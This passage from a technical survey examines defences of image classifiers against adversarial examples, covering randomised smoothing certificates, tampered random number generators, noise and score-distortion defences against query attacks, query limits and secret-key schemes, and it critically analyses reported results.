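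This reduces the problem to one dimension. For 90% of a bell curve with standard deviation 0.5 to lie on the "cat" side, the border must be 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 0.64. If the attacker moves the cloud towards the border by 0.3, 75% of it is still on the "cat" side, and 61% is after a move of 0.5. At 0.64 the centre of the cloud reaches the border and the vote is tied. Any other base classifier that starts with the same 90% labels at least as much of the moved cloud "cat", so its vote can't change at a distance below 0.64.

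Since this worst classifier could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. Real networks are usually somewhat more robust than their certificates guarantee. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with a version of PGD, they found adversarial examples for 17% of pictures at 1.5 times the certified radius and for 53% at twice the certified radius.

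### The ideal vote and the sampled one

The smoothed classifier $g$ is deterministic because it depends on exact probabilities over all possible noise. Nobody can compute those probabilities for a neural network, so in practice the defender estimates them from a sample of noisy copies of the picture. The sampled version is random and can make mistakes that $g$ would not.

Cohen and colleagues classify a picture by running the classifier on $n$ noisy copies and returning the most common class. They abstain if its lead over the runner-up could be due to chance. This test keeps the probability of returning a different class from $g$ below $\alpha$, which the defender chooses and usually sets to 0.1%. Abstentions can be more frequent than this. On ordinary ImageNet pictures with $\sigma = 0.25$, the method abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

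To certify a picture, the defender uses 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner and 100,000 new ones to estimate its share of the vote. The defender then replaces $p_A$ with a cautious lower limit and $p_B$ with one minus that limit. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies vote "cat" at $\sigma = 0.5$, the lower limit is about 89% and the certified radius is 0.61, instead of the 0.64 that the observed 90% would give. The probability of certifying a radius that is too large is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1\%$, a defender who certifies 10,000 pictures should expect no more than about ten false certificates.

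The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if the classifier gives all $n$ copies the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ is only $\alpha^{1/n}$.

| Noisy copies, all voting the same way | Lower limit on $p_A$ | Largest certified radius | With $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | $1.50\,\sigma$ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | $2.46\,\sigma$ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | $3.20\,\sigma$ | 1.60 |
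| 100,000 | 99.9931% | $3.81\,\sigma$ | 1.91 |

An attacker can also exploit abstention. A change slightly smaller than the certified radius can't alter $g$'s answer, but it may bring the vote so close to a tie that the sampled classifier usually abstains. In the example with 90% of votes for "cat", a change of 0.6 could leave "cat" with 53%, a lead too small to detect reliably with 100 copies. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

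### What the attacker may know

The proof covers every change smaller than $R$, including one found by an attacker who has the weights, the value of $\sigma$, the noise distribution and unlimited computing power. Masked gradients and badly chosen objectives therefore can't make the result look better than it is. For the other defences, robust accuracy is an upper limit that a better attack may lower. Certified accuracy at a radius $r$ is the share of pictures that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least $r$. Apart from sampling errors, it is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack within that radius.

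The ideal smoothed classifier thus satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle without any secret. The sampled version also needs noise that follows the stated normal distribution, with each sample independent of the others and of the picture. An attacker who knows the samples in advance, for example because the defender reuses a seed, can look for a picture on which those samples misrepresent the vote. The defender should therefore draw the noise unpredictably after the picture arrives.

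### Tampering with the random number generator

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tested what happens when the noise does not follow the stated distribution. Their attacker alters only the random number generator, not the network or the picture. Cryptographers have dealt with such an attack before. The US National Security Agency pushed for a standard to include the random number generator Dual EC, and the company RSA made it the default in its cryptographic library. Researchers suspected a back door early on, and documents leaked in 2013 confirmed that the agency had a programme for weakening encryption standards.

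Dahiya and colleagues altered PCG64, the default random number generator in NumPy, a widely used programming library. PCG64 produces 64 random bits at a time. To turn them into a normally distributed number, NumPy uses 8 bits to choose one of 256 slices of equal area under the bell curve, one bit to choose the sign, and the other 55 to choose a position within the slice. The attacker can tamper with any of these groups of bits.

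Changing some negative numbers into positive ones makes the noise lopsided. If the attacker changes every fifth negative number and $\sigma$ is 0.25, the noise raises pixel values by about 10/255 on average. Halving the slice number moves the noise towards zero, so the copies differ less from the original and the base classifier appears more consistent than it is. Skewing the position bits pushes numbers away from the centre of the bell curve. Dahiya and colleagues certified 500 CIFAR-10 pictures with each altered generator, using 10,000 copies per picture. With the original generator, the smoothed classifier classified 374 of them correctly.

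| Tampering | Radius inflated more than 1.5 times | Largest inflation | Of the 374, still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every negative number made positive | 28% of pictures | 81 times | 287 |
| Every fifth negative number made positive | 9% | 18 times | 363 |
| Every slice number halved | 26% | 41 times | 349 |
| Every fifth slice number halved | 7% | 6 times | 369 |
| Position bits skewed, strongest setting | 4% | 2 times | 361 |

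The percentages leave out pictures whose predicted class changed. The largest inflation, by a factor of 81, started from a radius of at most 0.01, because no certified radius can exceed 0.80 with 10,000 copies and $\sigma = 0.25$. Smaller inflations are more worrying, because a radius inflated by half covers changes that Cohen and colleagues' attack could sometimes exploit. The milder forms of tampering also barely affect accuracy, so a user who watches only accuracy would not notice them. An attacker could also shrink the radius to make the user waste computation on more samples or distrust a correct answer.

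How well standard tests detect an altered generator depends mainly on how much data they are run on. NIST publishes fifteen statistical tests for the random bits used in cryptography. Dahiya and colleagues ran them on 1,000 sequences from each generator, and a good generator should pass each test on at least 980. With a million bits per sequence, three of the tests detected every altered generator. These tests count the ones, track the running total and count unbroken runs of the same bit. A generator that made every fifth negative number positive passed them on only 299, 322 and 805 sequences, respectively.

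But for the two mild forms of tampering, the pass rates fell significantly only for sequences longer than 100,000 bits, while NIST recommends a minimum of 100 bits for these three tests. The claim that the NIST tests miss the attack therefore holds for short sequences, but these three tests detect it in long ones.

A tester can also check the normally distributed numbers a generator produces, rather than the raw bits. Dahiya and colleagues applied the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard test of normality, to 5,000 numbers from each generator with altered signs or slices. It easily detected a change to every fifth negative number but missed the halving of every fifth slice number. All six of their normality tests caught every altered version only when they repeated the tests with up to 100,000 numbers each. At that size, one of the six also rejected the original generator.

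This is the closest match to a cryptographic failure of randomness, but cryptography mainly requires numbers that an enemy can't predict, whereas a certificate requires numbers with the right distribution. An altered generator can be hard to predict and still produce false certificates. A generator can also pass statistical tests and still be predictable, so PCG64's success in those tests does not make it cryptographically secure, although Dahiya and colleagues describe it that way.

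A programmer who distrusts the computer's random numbers can pass them through a separate secure generator before making a cryptographic key, which happens rarely and needs few bytes. The same precaution takes much more computation in randomised smoothing, because certifying one CIFAR-10 picture with 100,000 copies requires about 300 million random numbers. A defender also can't run the full set of NIST tests continuously, because it takes hours. Kerckhoffs's principle concerns an enemy who knows the system, so it doesn't cover one who has rewritten part of it.

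### What the certificate costs

With 100,000 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for one from ImageNet. At that rate, certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures takes more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor, the figure that *RRISE* (2026) gives for the standard method. Classifying a picture without certifying it is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies.

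Recent work tries to avoid most of the sampling. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict how the noisy copies would vote, then calibrates the predictions once so that the resulting radii hold with high probability. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how noise passes through a simplified, locally linear version of the network, and reports nearly ten times faster certification.

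Smoothing also lowers clean accuracy, because the base classifier has to recognise very noisy pictures. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise typically moves a CIFAR-10 picture a distance of 28, more than forty times the radius of 0.64 in the earlier example. Networks trained only on ordinary pictures often fail under so much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. Their ImageNet results show that more noise allows larger radii but leaves fewer pictures recognisable.

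| Noise level $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at the radii where this level did best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0, 19% at radius 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

These radii are small for pictures of this size. An attacker limited to a distance of 1.0 can change 1,000 pixel values by about 8/255 each, but an ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 pixel values. Changing them all by 4/255, a common budget for ImageNet, gives a distance of 6.1, about twice the largest radius in the table.

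### Adding a denoiser

The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the defender can build that classifier from several parts. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) puts a public diffusion model in front of a standard classifier. The diffusion model removes most of the noise from each copy before the classifier labels it, so neither network needs retraining. Earlier researchers trained denoisers for this purpose, but their results were much weaker.

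Smoothing and diffusion models describe noise on different scales, so the defender first has to find the diffusion level $t$ at which

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$, the matching diffusion timestep $t$ has $\bar\alpha_t = 0.8$. The defender multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{0.8}$, and the diffusion model estimates the clean image in a single step. DiffPure, which offers no certificate, takes about a hundred steps.

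A single step is fast enough to repeat for thousands of copies, and it also gave better accuracy than the full random process. Its estimate is blurry but mostly faithful to the original, while the full process tends to add details that may belong to another class. A newer multi-step method without added randomness did better still. At $\sigma = 0.5$, it raised one classifier's accuracy on the cleaned pictures from 64% to 73%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

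On ImageNet, the denoiser raised the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 57% to 71.1%, with a clean accuracy of 82.8%. At radius 3.0, it reached only 13.1%, compared with more than 20% for the best earlier methods. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the denoiser adds content that was not in the original image when the noise is very strong. Training on a wide range of noise levels helped even when the denoiser was used at a single level. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a classifier correctly labelled 72.3% of images cleaned by a denoiser trained this way, compared with 60.1% for one trained only at that level.

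An attacker who has the weights of both networks can't invalidate these certificates, whereas DiffPure's measured robust accuracy fell as attacks improved.

### Certified accuracy by 2025 and 2026

Two studies improved on this approach. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, observed that the diffusion model estimates the noise imperfectly, so the classifier receives slightly wrong pictures. They searched for noise that made the cleaned picture especially misleading and trained the classifier on the result. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, replaced the two networks with one, which they first trained to represent noisy and clean versions of a picture in the same way.

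| Certified accuracy | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 61% | 43% | 22% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 73.4% | 61.4% | 39.2% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 69.6% | 62.8% | 46.6% | 74% | 64% | 40% |

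The 2022 figures for CIFAR-10 come from a version whose classifier Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned on denoised images. That classifier is also a large network pretrained on a much larger image dataset, which partly explains why this version still leads at small radii. The 2022 method reached 57.0% at radius 0.5 and 42.8% at radius 1.0 when rerun with the smaller classifier that Hedayatnia and colleagues used, so Hedayatnia and colleagues' training method added about 4 to 6 percentage points.

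Their ImageNet figures are the highest in the table but come from only 100 pictures, so the 74% could easily be off by eight or nine points. The 2022 method reached 68% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 in their comparison. Lei and colleagues used 500 pictures, and their largest improvement was in speed. With 10,000 copies, their standard model certified an ImageNet picture in 6 seconds, while the 2022 method took almost four minutes. A deeper version, with 100,000 copies, produced the ImageNet figures in the table and took 1 minute 41 seconds.

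The table does not include every strong method. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses a diffusion model as the classifier and reports clearly better results than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 at radii 0.25 and 0.5. But certifying one picture this way takes 100 million to 1 billion runs of the network.

Most rows also combine classifiers with different noise levels, choosing the best one for each radius, so a defender who has to pick one level in advance would do worse than those rows show. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) let the noise level vary from picture to picture. They chose the level with a second smoothed classifier, which has its own certificate, because an attacker might alter a picture to change its noise level. They proved that the final answer is safe within the smaller of the two radii, and that the two probabilities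 of error add up to at most $\alpha$ if each certificate is allowed $\alpha/2$. Certifying a CIFAR-10 picture took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.25 | At 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, $\sigma = 0.25$ | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed noise, $\sigma = 1.0$ | 48.0% | 32.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| Noise chosen for each picture | 70.5% | 45.3% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

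Sun and colleagues further trained the classifier in the last row to suit the chosen noise levels, so varying the noise may not account for all of that row's advantage. The last column is the one to compare with earlier tests, because a radius of 1.75 covers every change within the usual budget of 8/255. Attacks within that budget leave DiffPure with 42% to 47% accuracy, while the best certified figure here is 8.8%. The certificate is a stricter test, since it also covers large changes to a few pixels, and many pictures without a certificate may still be safe. But so far, a defender can get a guarantee covering the whole of the usual budget for only a small share of pictures.

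## Attackers who can ask again and again

A randomised classifier may label the same picture differently each time, so an attacker whose picture fails can submit it again. An attacker without the weights can also use queries to search, by changing the picture slightly each time and keeping the changes that lower the classifier's confidence, although randomness makes this search harder.

### One mistake is enough

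Lucas and colleagues call the problem of resubmission the nag factor, after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. The attacker submits the same picture repeatedly, needs to see only the label, and succeeds the first time the classifier makes a mistake. This suits someone who can easily make many attempts and gains from a single success, such as a user trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter. If each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $N$ answers are right with probability $p^N$. For $p = 0.95$, the chance that every answer is right is 36% for twenty answers and 0.6% for a hundred.

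They measured the effect on randomised smoothing with CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they ran the base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies, shuffled the results into groups of $n$, and treated the most common label in each group as one answer. With $n = 100$, this gives 1,000 answers per image. They compared this with a version that resets the random seed before every prediction, so it always adds the same noise. The fixed version's accuracy stayed the same however often the attacker asked. The random version's accuracy fell below it at every group size they tried, including the 100 that Cohen and colleagues had used.

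Nobody had altered these pictures, so the test measured only how often smoothing makes a mistake by chance. Voting prevents most such mistakes. Suppose the base classifier labels 70% of a picture's noisy copies correctly and gives the rest the same wrong label. A vote of 100 copies then fails only about once in 45,000 attempts. At 55%, the vote fails or ties 18% of the time, and the chance that twenty votes in a row are all correct is about 2%. Repeated attempts therefore help the attacker mainly on pictures where the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues' procedure abstains on many of these, whereas Lucas and colleagues accepted the most common label however small its lead.

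### When a fixed seed is the worse choice

Lucas and colleagues conclude that a randomised classifier is always more vulnerable to a persistent attacker than a deterministic one, but the inequality in their proof holds only on average over seeds. It states that $p^N \leq q$, where $p$ is the probability that the randomised classifier is right on one attempt, $N$ is the number of attempts, and $q$ is the probability that the same classifier with a fixed seed is right. For one picture and one seed, the fixed version is either always right or always wrong. If $p = 0.95$, then 5% of seeds produce a classifier that gets the picture wrong every time, and the randomised version would be better than any of these. Averaged over seeds, the fixed version withstands twenty attempts 95% of the time and the randomised one 36% of the time. A defender who uses one seed for many pictures can expect a similar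 average, unless the seed happens to be bad for the whole collection.

The average also applies only if the attacker cannot choose pictures to suit the seed. An attacker who learns the seed can test pictures on another computer and submit only those that work, as in the fixed-draw tests of DiffPure. Even without the seed, an attacker who finds a successful picture by trial and error can reuse it every time, as can anyone else facing the same classifier. Against the random version, a picture that works 5% of the time must be submitted about twenty times for each success. A fixed seed is therefore a worse defence than the random version if attackers can reuse or share a success, but a better one if they need a single success with one particular picture.

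A fixed seed does little against an attacker who has many pictures to try. If each of twenty different pictures has an independent 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, whether or not the seed is fixed. The defender could instead compute the noise from the picture and a secret key, so that the same picture always gets the same answer. But the attacker could then get fresh noise by changing one pixel value by 1.

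Fixing the random seed invalidates the certificate that randomised smoothing provides. But when Lucas and colleagues ran PGD attacks against both fixed and fresh noise, knowing the noise made almost no difference once the classifier voted over five or more noisy copies of the input. Perhaps this is because a vote over even a few copies is close to the average over all the noise.

Repeatable answers make a defence easier to test. Lucas and colleagues searched small slices of the space around each picture point by point and compared the results with PGD in the same slices. For k-winners-take-all, the search found 95% of the known vulnerable pictures, while a single run of PGD found 63%, compared with 92% for an undefended network. The larger gap for k-winners-take-all is a sign of masked gradients, and random answers would have made it harder to detect.

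### Searching with noisy answers

Many services hide their weights but return a score for each class. An attacker can use those scores to estimate the gradient:

$$g = \frac{f(x+\mu u) - f(x)}{\mu}\,u$$

Here $f$ is the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, $u$ is a random direction and $\mu$ is the size of the trial step. Square Attack changes a random square of the picture and keeps the change if the lead shrinks, so it doesn't need the estimate.

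Both methods compare two answers that may differ very little. Suppose a trial change reduces the lead from 2.00 to 1.99, and the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each answer. In 47% of comparisons, the attacker then sees the lead grow instead of shrink. Averaging 100 answers for each picture reduces this to 24%. Making the trial change ten times as large has the same effect without extra queries, if the lead shrinks in proportion.

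Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested input noise against eight attacks and reported that even a small amount neutralised most of them. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, thought this too optimistic because attackers can take larger trial steps. On CIFAR-10, an attack that estimates gradients almost always succeeded when its trial steps were as large as the defender's noise. Attackers can't enlarge the steps indefinitely, though, because the change over a long step poorly approximates the slope at the starting point.

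Qin and colleagues also proved theorems in which the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's step determines how slowly the attack converges. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, object that these are upper bounds. Such bounds limit how badly the attack can do, but a defender needs a guarantee that the attack will do at least that badly.

Noise can also go into the network's hidden layers. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) found that hidden-layer noise often protects better than input noise for the same loss of clean accuracy. They count an attack as successful only if the classifier's average output is wrong. A picture that fools the classifier on 30% of noise draws would usually not count, although an attacker who needs one mistake could submit it ten times and succeed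 with 97% probability. Their analysis also assumes that the noise leaves the average output unchanged. Under that assumption, every adversarial example for the original network still works against the defended one, and the noise only makes it harder to find.

Defending against both kinds of attacker at once is difficult. Voting over many noisy copies reduces chance mistakes, but Qin and colleagues point out that it also gives a searching attacker more accurate answers.

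### What averaging costs

An attacker with a fixed number of queries must choose between getting more accurate answers and taking more steps. Nguyen and colleagues gave Square Attack 10,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10 and measured the model's remaining accuracy.

| Where the defence adds noise | One answer per trial picture | Average of ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 27.1% | 3.2% |
| Hidden features | 58.4% | 23.1% |

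Averaging ten answers helped the attack far more than the tenfold reduction in steps hurt it. With only 1,000 queries, however, averaging ten answers worked less well than averaging five. The model defended with input noise kept 30.2% accuracy when the attack averaged ten answers and 24.2% when it averaged five. In Qin and colleagues' tests, also limited to 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers per picture reduced Square Attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 30.1% to 12.1%. But on ImageNet, the failure rate of an attack that estimates gradients rose slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%, because averaging left it too few steps.

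Noise was more useful when added to an already robust network. When Qin and colleagues added it to an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, the share of Square Attacks that failed rose from 49.9% to 73.0%, even though the attacker could choose the step size and the number of answers to average. Clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

### Random Logit Scaling

In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) randomise only the network's scores. For each query, their defence multiplies all the scores by the same random number $m$, for example between 0.5 and 10, before the service converts them into probabilities. If the original probabilities of two classes are 60% and 40%, they become 55% and 45% for $m = 0.5$, and 88% and 12% for $m = 5$. The order of the classes never changes, so clean accuracy stays the same and an attacker gains nothing by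 resubmitting a picture. However, users can no longer rely on the stated confidence.

Dashtbani and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the defence but not $m$. They ran Square Attack on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 12.75/255 and up to 1,000 steps, so averaging ten answers per step took up to 10,000 queries per picture. The last column comes from a separate test on fewer pictures.

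| Defence | Attack success, one answer | Average of 10 | Best result with 25, 50 or 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, weaker setting | 56.8% | 82.7% | 97.0% |
| Input noise, stronger setting | 57.0% | 74.2% | 94.9% |
| Score noise | 56.5% | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| Feature noise | 58.9% | 71.6% | 86.6% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 55.5% | 74.1% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 75.7% |

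Random scaling did best in every column, but with enough averaging, the attack still succeeded on about three-quarters of the pictures. In another test, without averaging, raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 queries increased success against the narrower range only from 51.3% to 56.4%. Dashtbani and colleagues took this as a sign of genuine robustness, but the results in the last column suggest that the ordinary attack was getting stuck while many adversarial examples remained to be found.

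An attacker who knows the design may not need to average. Suppose the three highest scores are 6, 4 and 1. The top class leads the second by 2 and the third by 5, a ratio of 0.4. Multiplying the scores by $m = 10$ makes the leads 20 and 50 but leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio reaches zero exactly when the second class catches up with the first, so the attacker can minimise it without knowing $m$. The attacker could also minimise the lead over the second class divided by the spread of all the scores, since $m$ cancels there too. Rounded probabilities could hide some of this information, but in Dashtbani and colleagues' threat model the service returns the scaled scores. Their adaptive tests of the defence used only averaging, so the table does not cover such an attack.

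### Distorting the scores without randomness

Averaging removes only noise that changes from one answer to the next, so some defences distort the scores in a fixed way. Adversarial Attack on Attackers, a defence from 2022, makes the visible lead grow over certain ranges where the true lead shrinks. Dashtbani and colleagues got around it with their Pendulum attack, which reverses direction whenever the search stalls and raised Square Attack's success from 45.8% to 81.4%. Fu and colleagues describe much the same attack.

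Their own Dashed Line Defense switches between rising and falling ranges too often for such reversals to work. It divides the true lead $L$ into intervals of length 6, and each interval into narrow strips. In the interval from 0 to 6, the visible lead is

$$1.8 + 0.7L \ \text{ in half of the strips}, \qquad 1.8 - 0.3L \ \text{ in the others.}$$

If the visible lead falls, the true lead may have fallen too, or the picture may only have moved into a different kind of strip. Fu and colleagues prove that an ordinary attack on a random version of the defence almost never succeeds, even with unlimited queries, but they assume that the attacker treats the visible lead as the true one.

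Fu and colleagues tested four versions of Square Attack on ImageNet, with 2,500 queries and a budget of about 13/255. One of their defended networks kept 72.3% accuracy against the ordinary version and 71.9% against the one that reverses direction. It kept 64.8% when the attack accepted half of the changes that seemed to make things worse, and 60.9% when it accepted such changes less often as the search went on. They treat 60.9% as the worst case, but that last attack is too weak to show how the defence would fare against a good one. It left even the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, compared with 1.6% under the ordinary version.

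A better attack follows from the formula. A visible lead above 1.8 must come from the first rule, and one below 1.8 from the second. An attacker who sees 3.9 can calculate that the true lead is $(3.9-1.8)/0.7 = 3$, and one who sees 0.9 gets $(1.8-0.9)/0.3 = 3$. The same calculation works in every other interval. Anyone who knows the defence's two settings can therefore undo it with a single query and run the ordinary attack. Fu and colleagues did not test this. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the settings are part of the design unless the defender treats them as a secret key.

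They rejected the random version for practical use because an attacker could repeat a query until both possible values appeared. They said this would take five queries on average when the two values are equally likely, but the correct average is three. An attacker actually needs only one query, because either value is enough to tell which rule produced it.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that uses the network's own gradients to choose misleading scores for each picture. It looks for scores whose apparent slope points away from the true one, while keeping the label and limiting the total change in the probabilities. On ImageNet, it reduced Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 97.9% to 33.8% for one network.

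Javeri and colleagues ran two adaptive tests on that network. Averaging ten answers succeeded 24.0% of the time and the Pendulum attack 30.1%, both worse than the ordinary attack. Averaging identical answers wastes nine queries out of ten, and Dashtbani and colleagues had built Pendulum for a different defence. Neither test exploits a weakness specific to Gradient Confusion.

On CIFAR-10, the apparent direction was typically only 25 to 28 degrees from the true one. A step 28 degrees off still makes 88% of the progress of a perfect step, and a very small random step would mislead the attacker about 16% of the time. Errors at that rate should slow an attack rather than stop it. Yet Square Attack's successes on CIFAR-10 took only 11 queries on average, and about 70% of the attacks had not succeeded after 1,000 queries. The search may have got stuck on pictures whose visible lead was misleadingly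 small. If so, an attack that sometimes accepts apparent setbacks could do better.

Random scaling, Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion all leave the network's labels unchanged, so they do nothing against attacks that use only labels. Dashtbani and colleagues consider these attacks less urgent because they usually need many more queries. But Nguyen and colleagues found that one of them, RayS, did more damage than the attacks that used scores, even against defended networks.

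### Ciphers and query limits

Cryptographers design ciphers to stay secure even when attackers can make many queries. In a standard definition of secure encryption, the attacker may ask for encryptions of any messages, limited only by what is feasible to compute. The attacker then chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and guesses which one was encrypted. The cipher is secure if no feasible attack does noticeably better than a coin toss. The attacker may also request new encryptions of the same two messages, so a cipher without a nonce or fresh randomness would fail this test immediately.

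Fresh randomness makes repeated queries useless against a good cipher, because without the key, different encryptions of the same message have nothing useful in common. It can make repeated queries worthwhile against a classifier, because the attacker can average the noisy answers, and that average must be informative for the classifier to be useful. Encryption standards limit how many messages one key may protect, but the limits are usually enormous, and the defender can change the key before reaching them.

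A closer comparison is a bank card's PIN, which has only 10,000 possible values but can still protect the card because the card locks after a few wrong attempts. Phones that unlock by recognising a face usually ask for a passcode after a few failures. Online image services often limit the rate of queries and charge for each picture, but these barriers are much weaker. At a dollar per thousand pictures, 10,000 queries cost ten dollars, and an attacker can spread them over several accounts. A classifier that runs on the attacker's own computer has no enforceable query limit.

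A query limit is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle because it restricts what the attacker can do, not what the attacker knows. It is a fair assumption if the defender enforces it across all accounts and states the number. The researchers chose the limits of 1,000 to 10,000 queries in these experiments. A service could also look for suspiciously similar queries, but Qin and colleagues note that an attacker can space them out, which forces the defender to store and search a long query history.

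A query limit doesn't help if the attacker can prepare the picture on a substitute network. Qin and colleagues left out such attacks, arguing that attackers can rarely obtain the service's training data. But in Carlini and Wagner's work on dropout, most adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on different data. An attacker with a good enough substitute may need to query the service only once.

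## Secret keys built into image classifiers

Most of the defences described so far draw new random values for each picture. Some researchers have instead built a fixed secret key into the classifier, as in a cipher, and assumed that the attacker knows nearly everything else. One scheme has about $10^{1930}$ possible keys. Even so, attackers have often fooled keyed classifiers with a wrong key or no key.

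### Scrambling the pixels

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) describes a defence based on Kerckhoffs's principle. The key is a secret order for the pixels. The defender rearranges every picture in this order, both when training the network and when using it. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so there are 784!, or about $10^{1930}$, possible orders.

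Taran and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture and the training data and can see the label for any submitted picture, but can't see inside the classifier. They seem to have prepared their adversarial examples on an ordinary network. On MNIST, these examples caused error rates of 92% to 100% on the ordinary network and 9% to 18% on the keyed one. Three of the four attacks were versions of Carlini and Wagner's smallest-change attack, which produces examples that often fail on networks other than the one they were made for. The fourth, a single step along the gradient, is normally a weaker attack but did the most damage to the keyed network, with error rates of 18.0% on MNIST and 27.5% on pictures of clothing.

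Scrambling a whole image destroys the local patterns that most image networks depend on. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, measured a clean accuracy of only 65% for this method on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet. Their own defence changes pixel values only within small square blocks. An earlier version, *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020), uses the same secret key to shuffle the values within every block. The later paper adds two alternatives to shuffling. One replaces each value $v$ with $255-v$ at a secret half of the positions in a block, and the other encrypts the values at those positions.

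With blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, all three versions kept a clean accuracy of 92% to 93% on CIFAR-10. When AprilPyone and Kiya gave the attacker the weights but not the key, PGD with a guessed key and a budget of 8/255 succeeded on only 2% to 5% of pictures.

### A key that selects a hidden rule

In *The Taboo Trap*, Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2019) used the key to determine a rule that restricts how the network behaves, such as a maximum response for each layer. They first recorded how strongly the network's units respond to ordinary pictures, then chose the rule and retrained the network to obey it on such pictures. An adversarial example may break the rule, and the classifier then raises an alarm. Checking the rule takes almost no computation.

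The table shows how often three such rules, each in its own network, detected adversarial examples on MNIST. False alarms stayed below 1%.

| Attack | Maximum for each layer | Limit of 1, first layer only | Three allowed ranges, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step along the gradient | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 94% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepFool, a smallest-change attack | 1% | 12% | 6% |

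The rules do behave differently, but that also means a defender can pick a weak one. Each of the three missed at least 88% of the DeepFool examples, although that attack wasn't designed to evade them. Shumailov and colleagues accept that attacks with many steps can break the defence, which they intended as a low-compute filter for attacks that also take little compute.

One can judge whether a key protects a classifier as well as it would a cipher by asking how many keys there are and whether the classifier behaves differently under each. It also matters whether an attacker could train networks under other keys and craft adversarial examples that transfer, whether answers to queries help the attacker, and whether the defender can change the key without retraining.

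### Many keys with the same effect

AprilPyone and Kiya tested the method that inverts half of the values against an attacker who had the weights and a guessed key. Larger blocks allowed many more keys but often gave much less protection.

| Block size | Possible keys | Clean accuracy | Success of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 924 | 95.3% | 9.6% |
| 4 × 4 | $3.2 \times 10^{13}$ | 93.4% | 4.6% |
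| 8 × 8 | $3.6 \times 10^{56}$ | 91.5% | 84.3% |
| 16 × 16 | $4.5 \times 10^{229}$ | 92.7% | 99.0% |

An attacker who has the weights can try all 924 keys for the smallest blocks and see which one makes the classifier accurate. The largest blocks have too many keys to try, but a random key works almost as well as the right one. Perhaps the network cannot learn such a large pattern of inversions and instead learns features that survive inversion, which would make it insensitive to the key.

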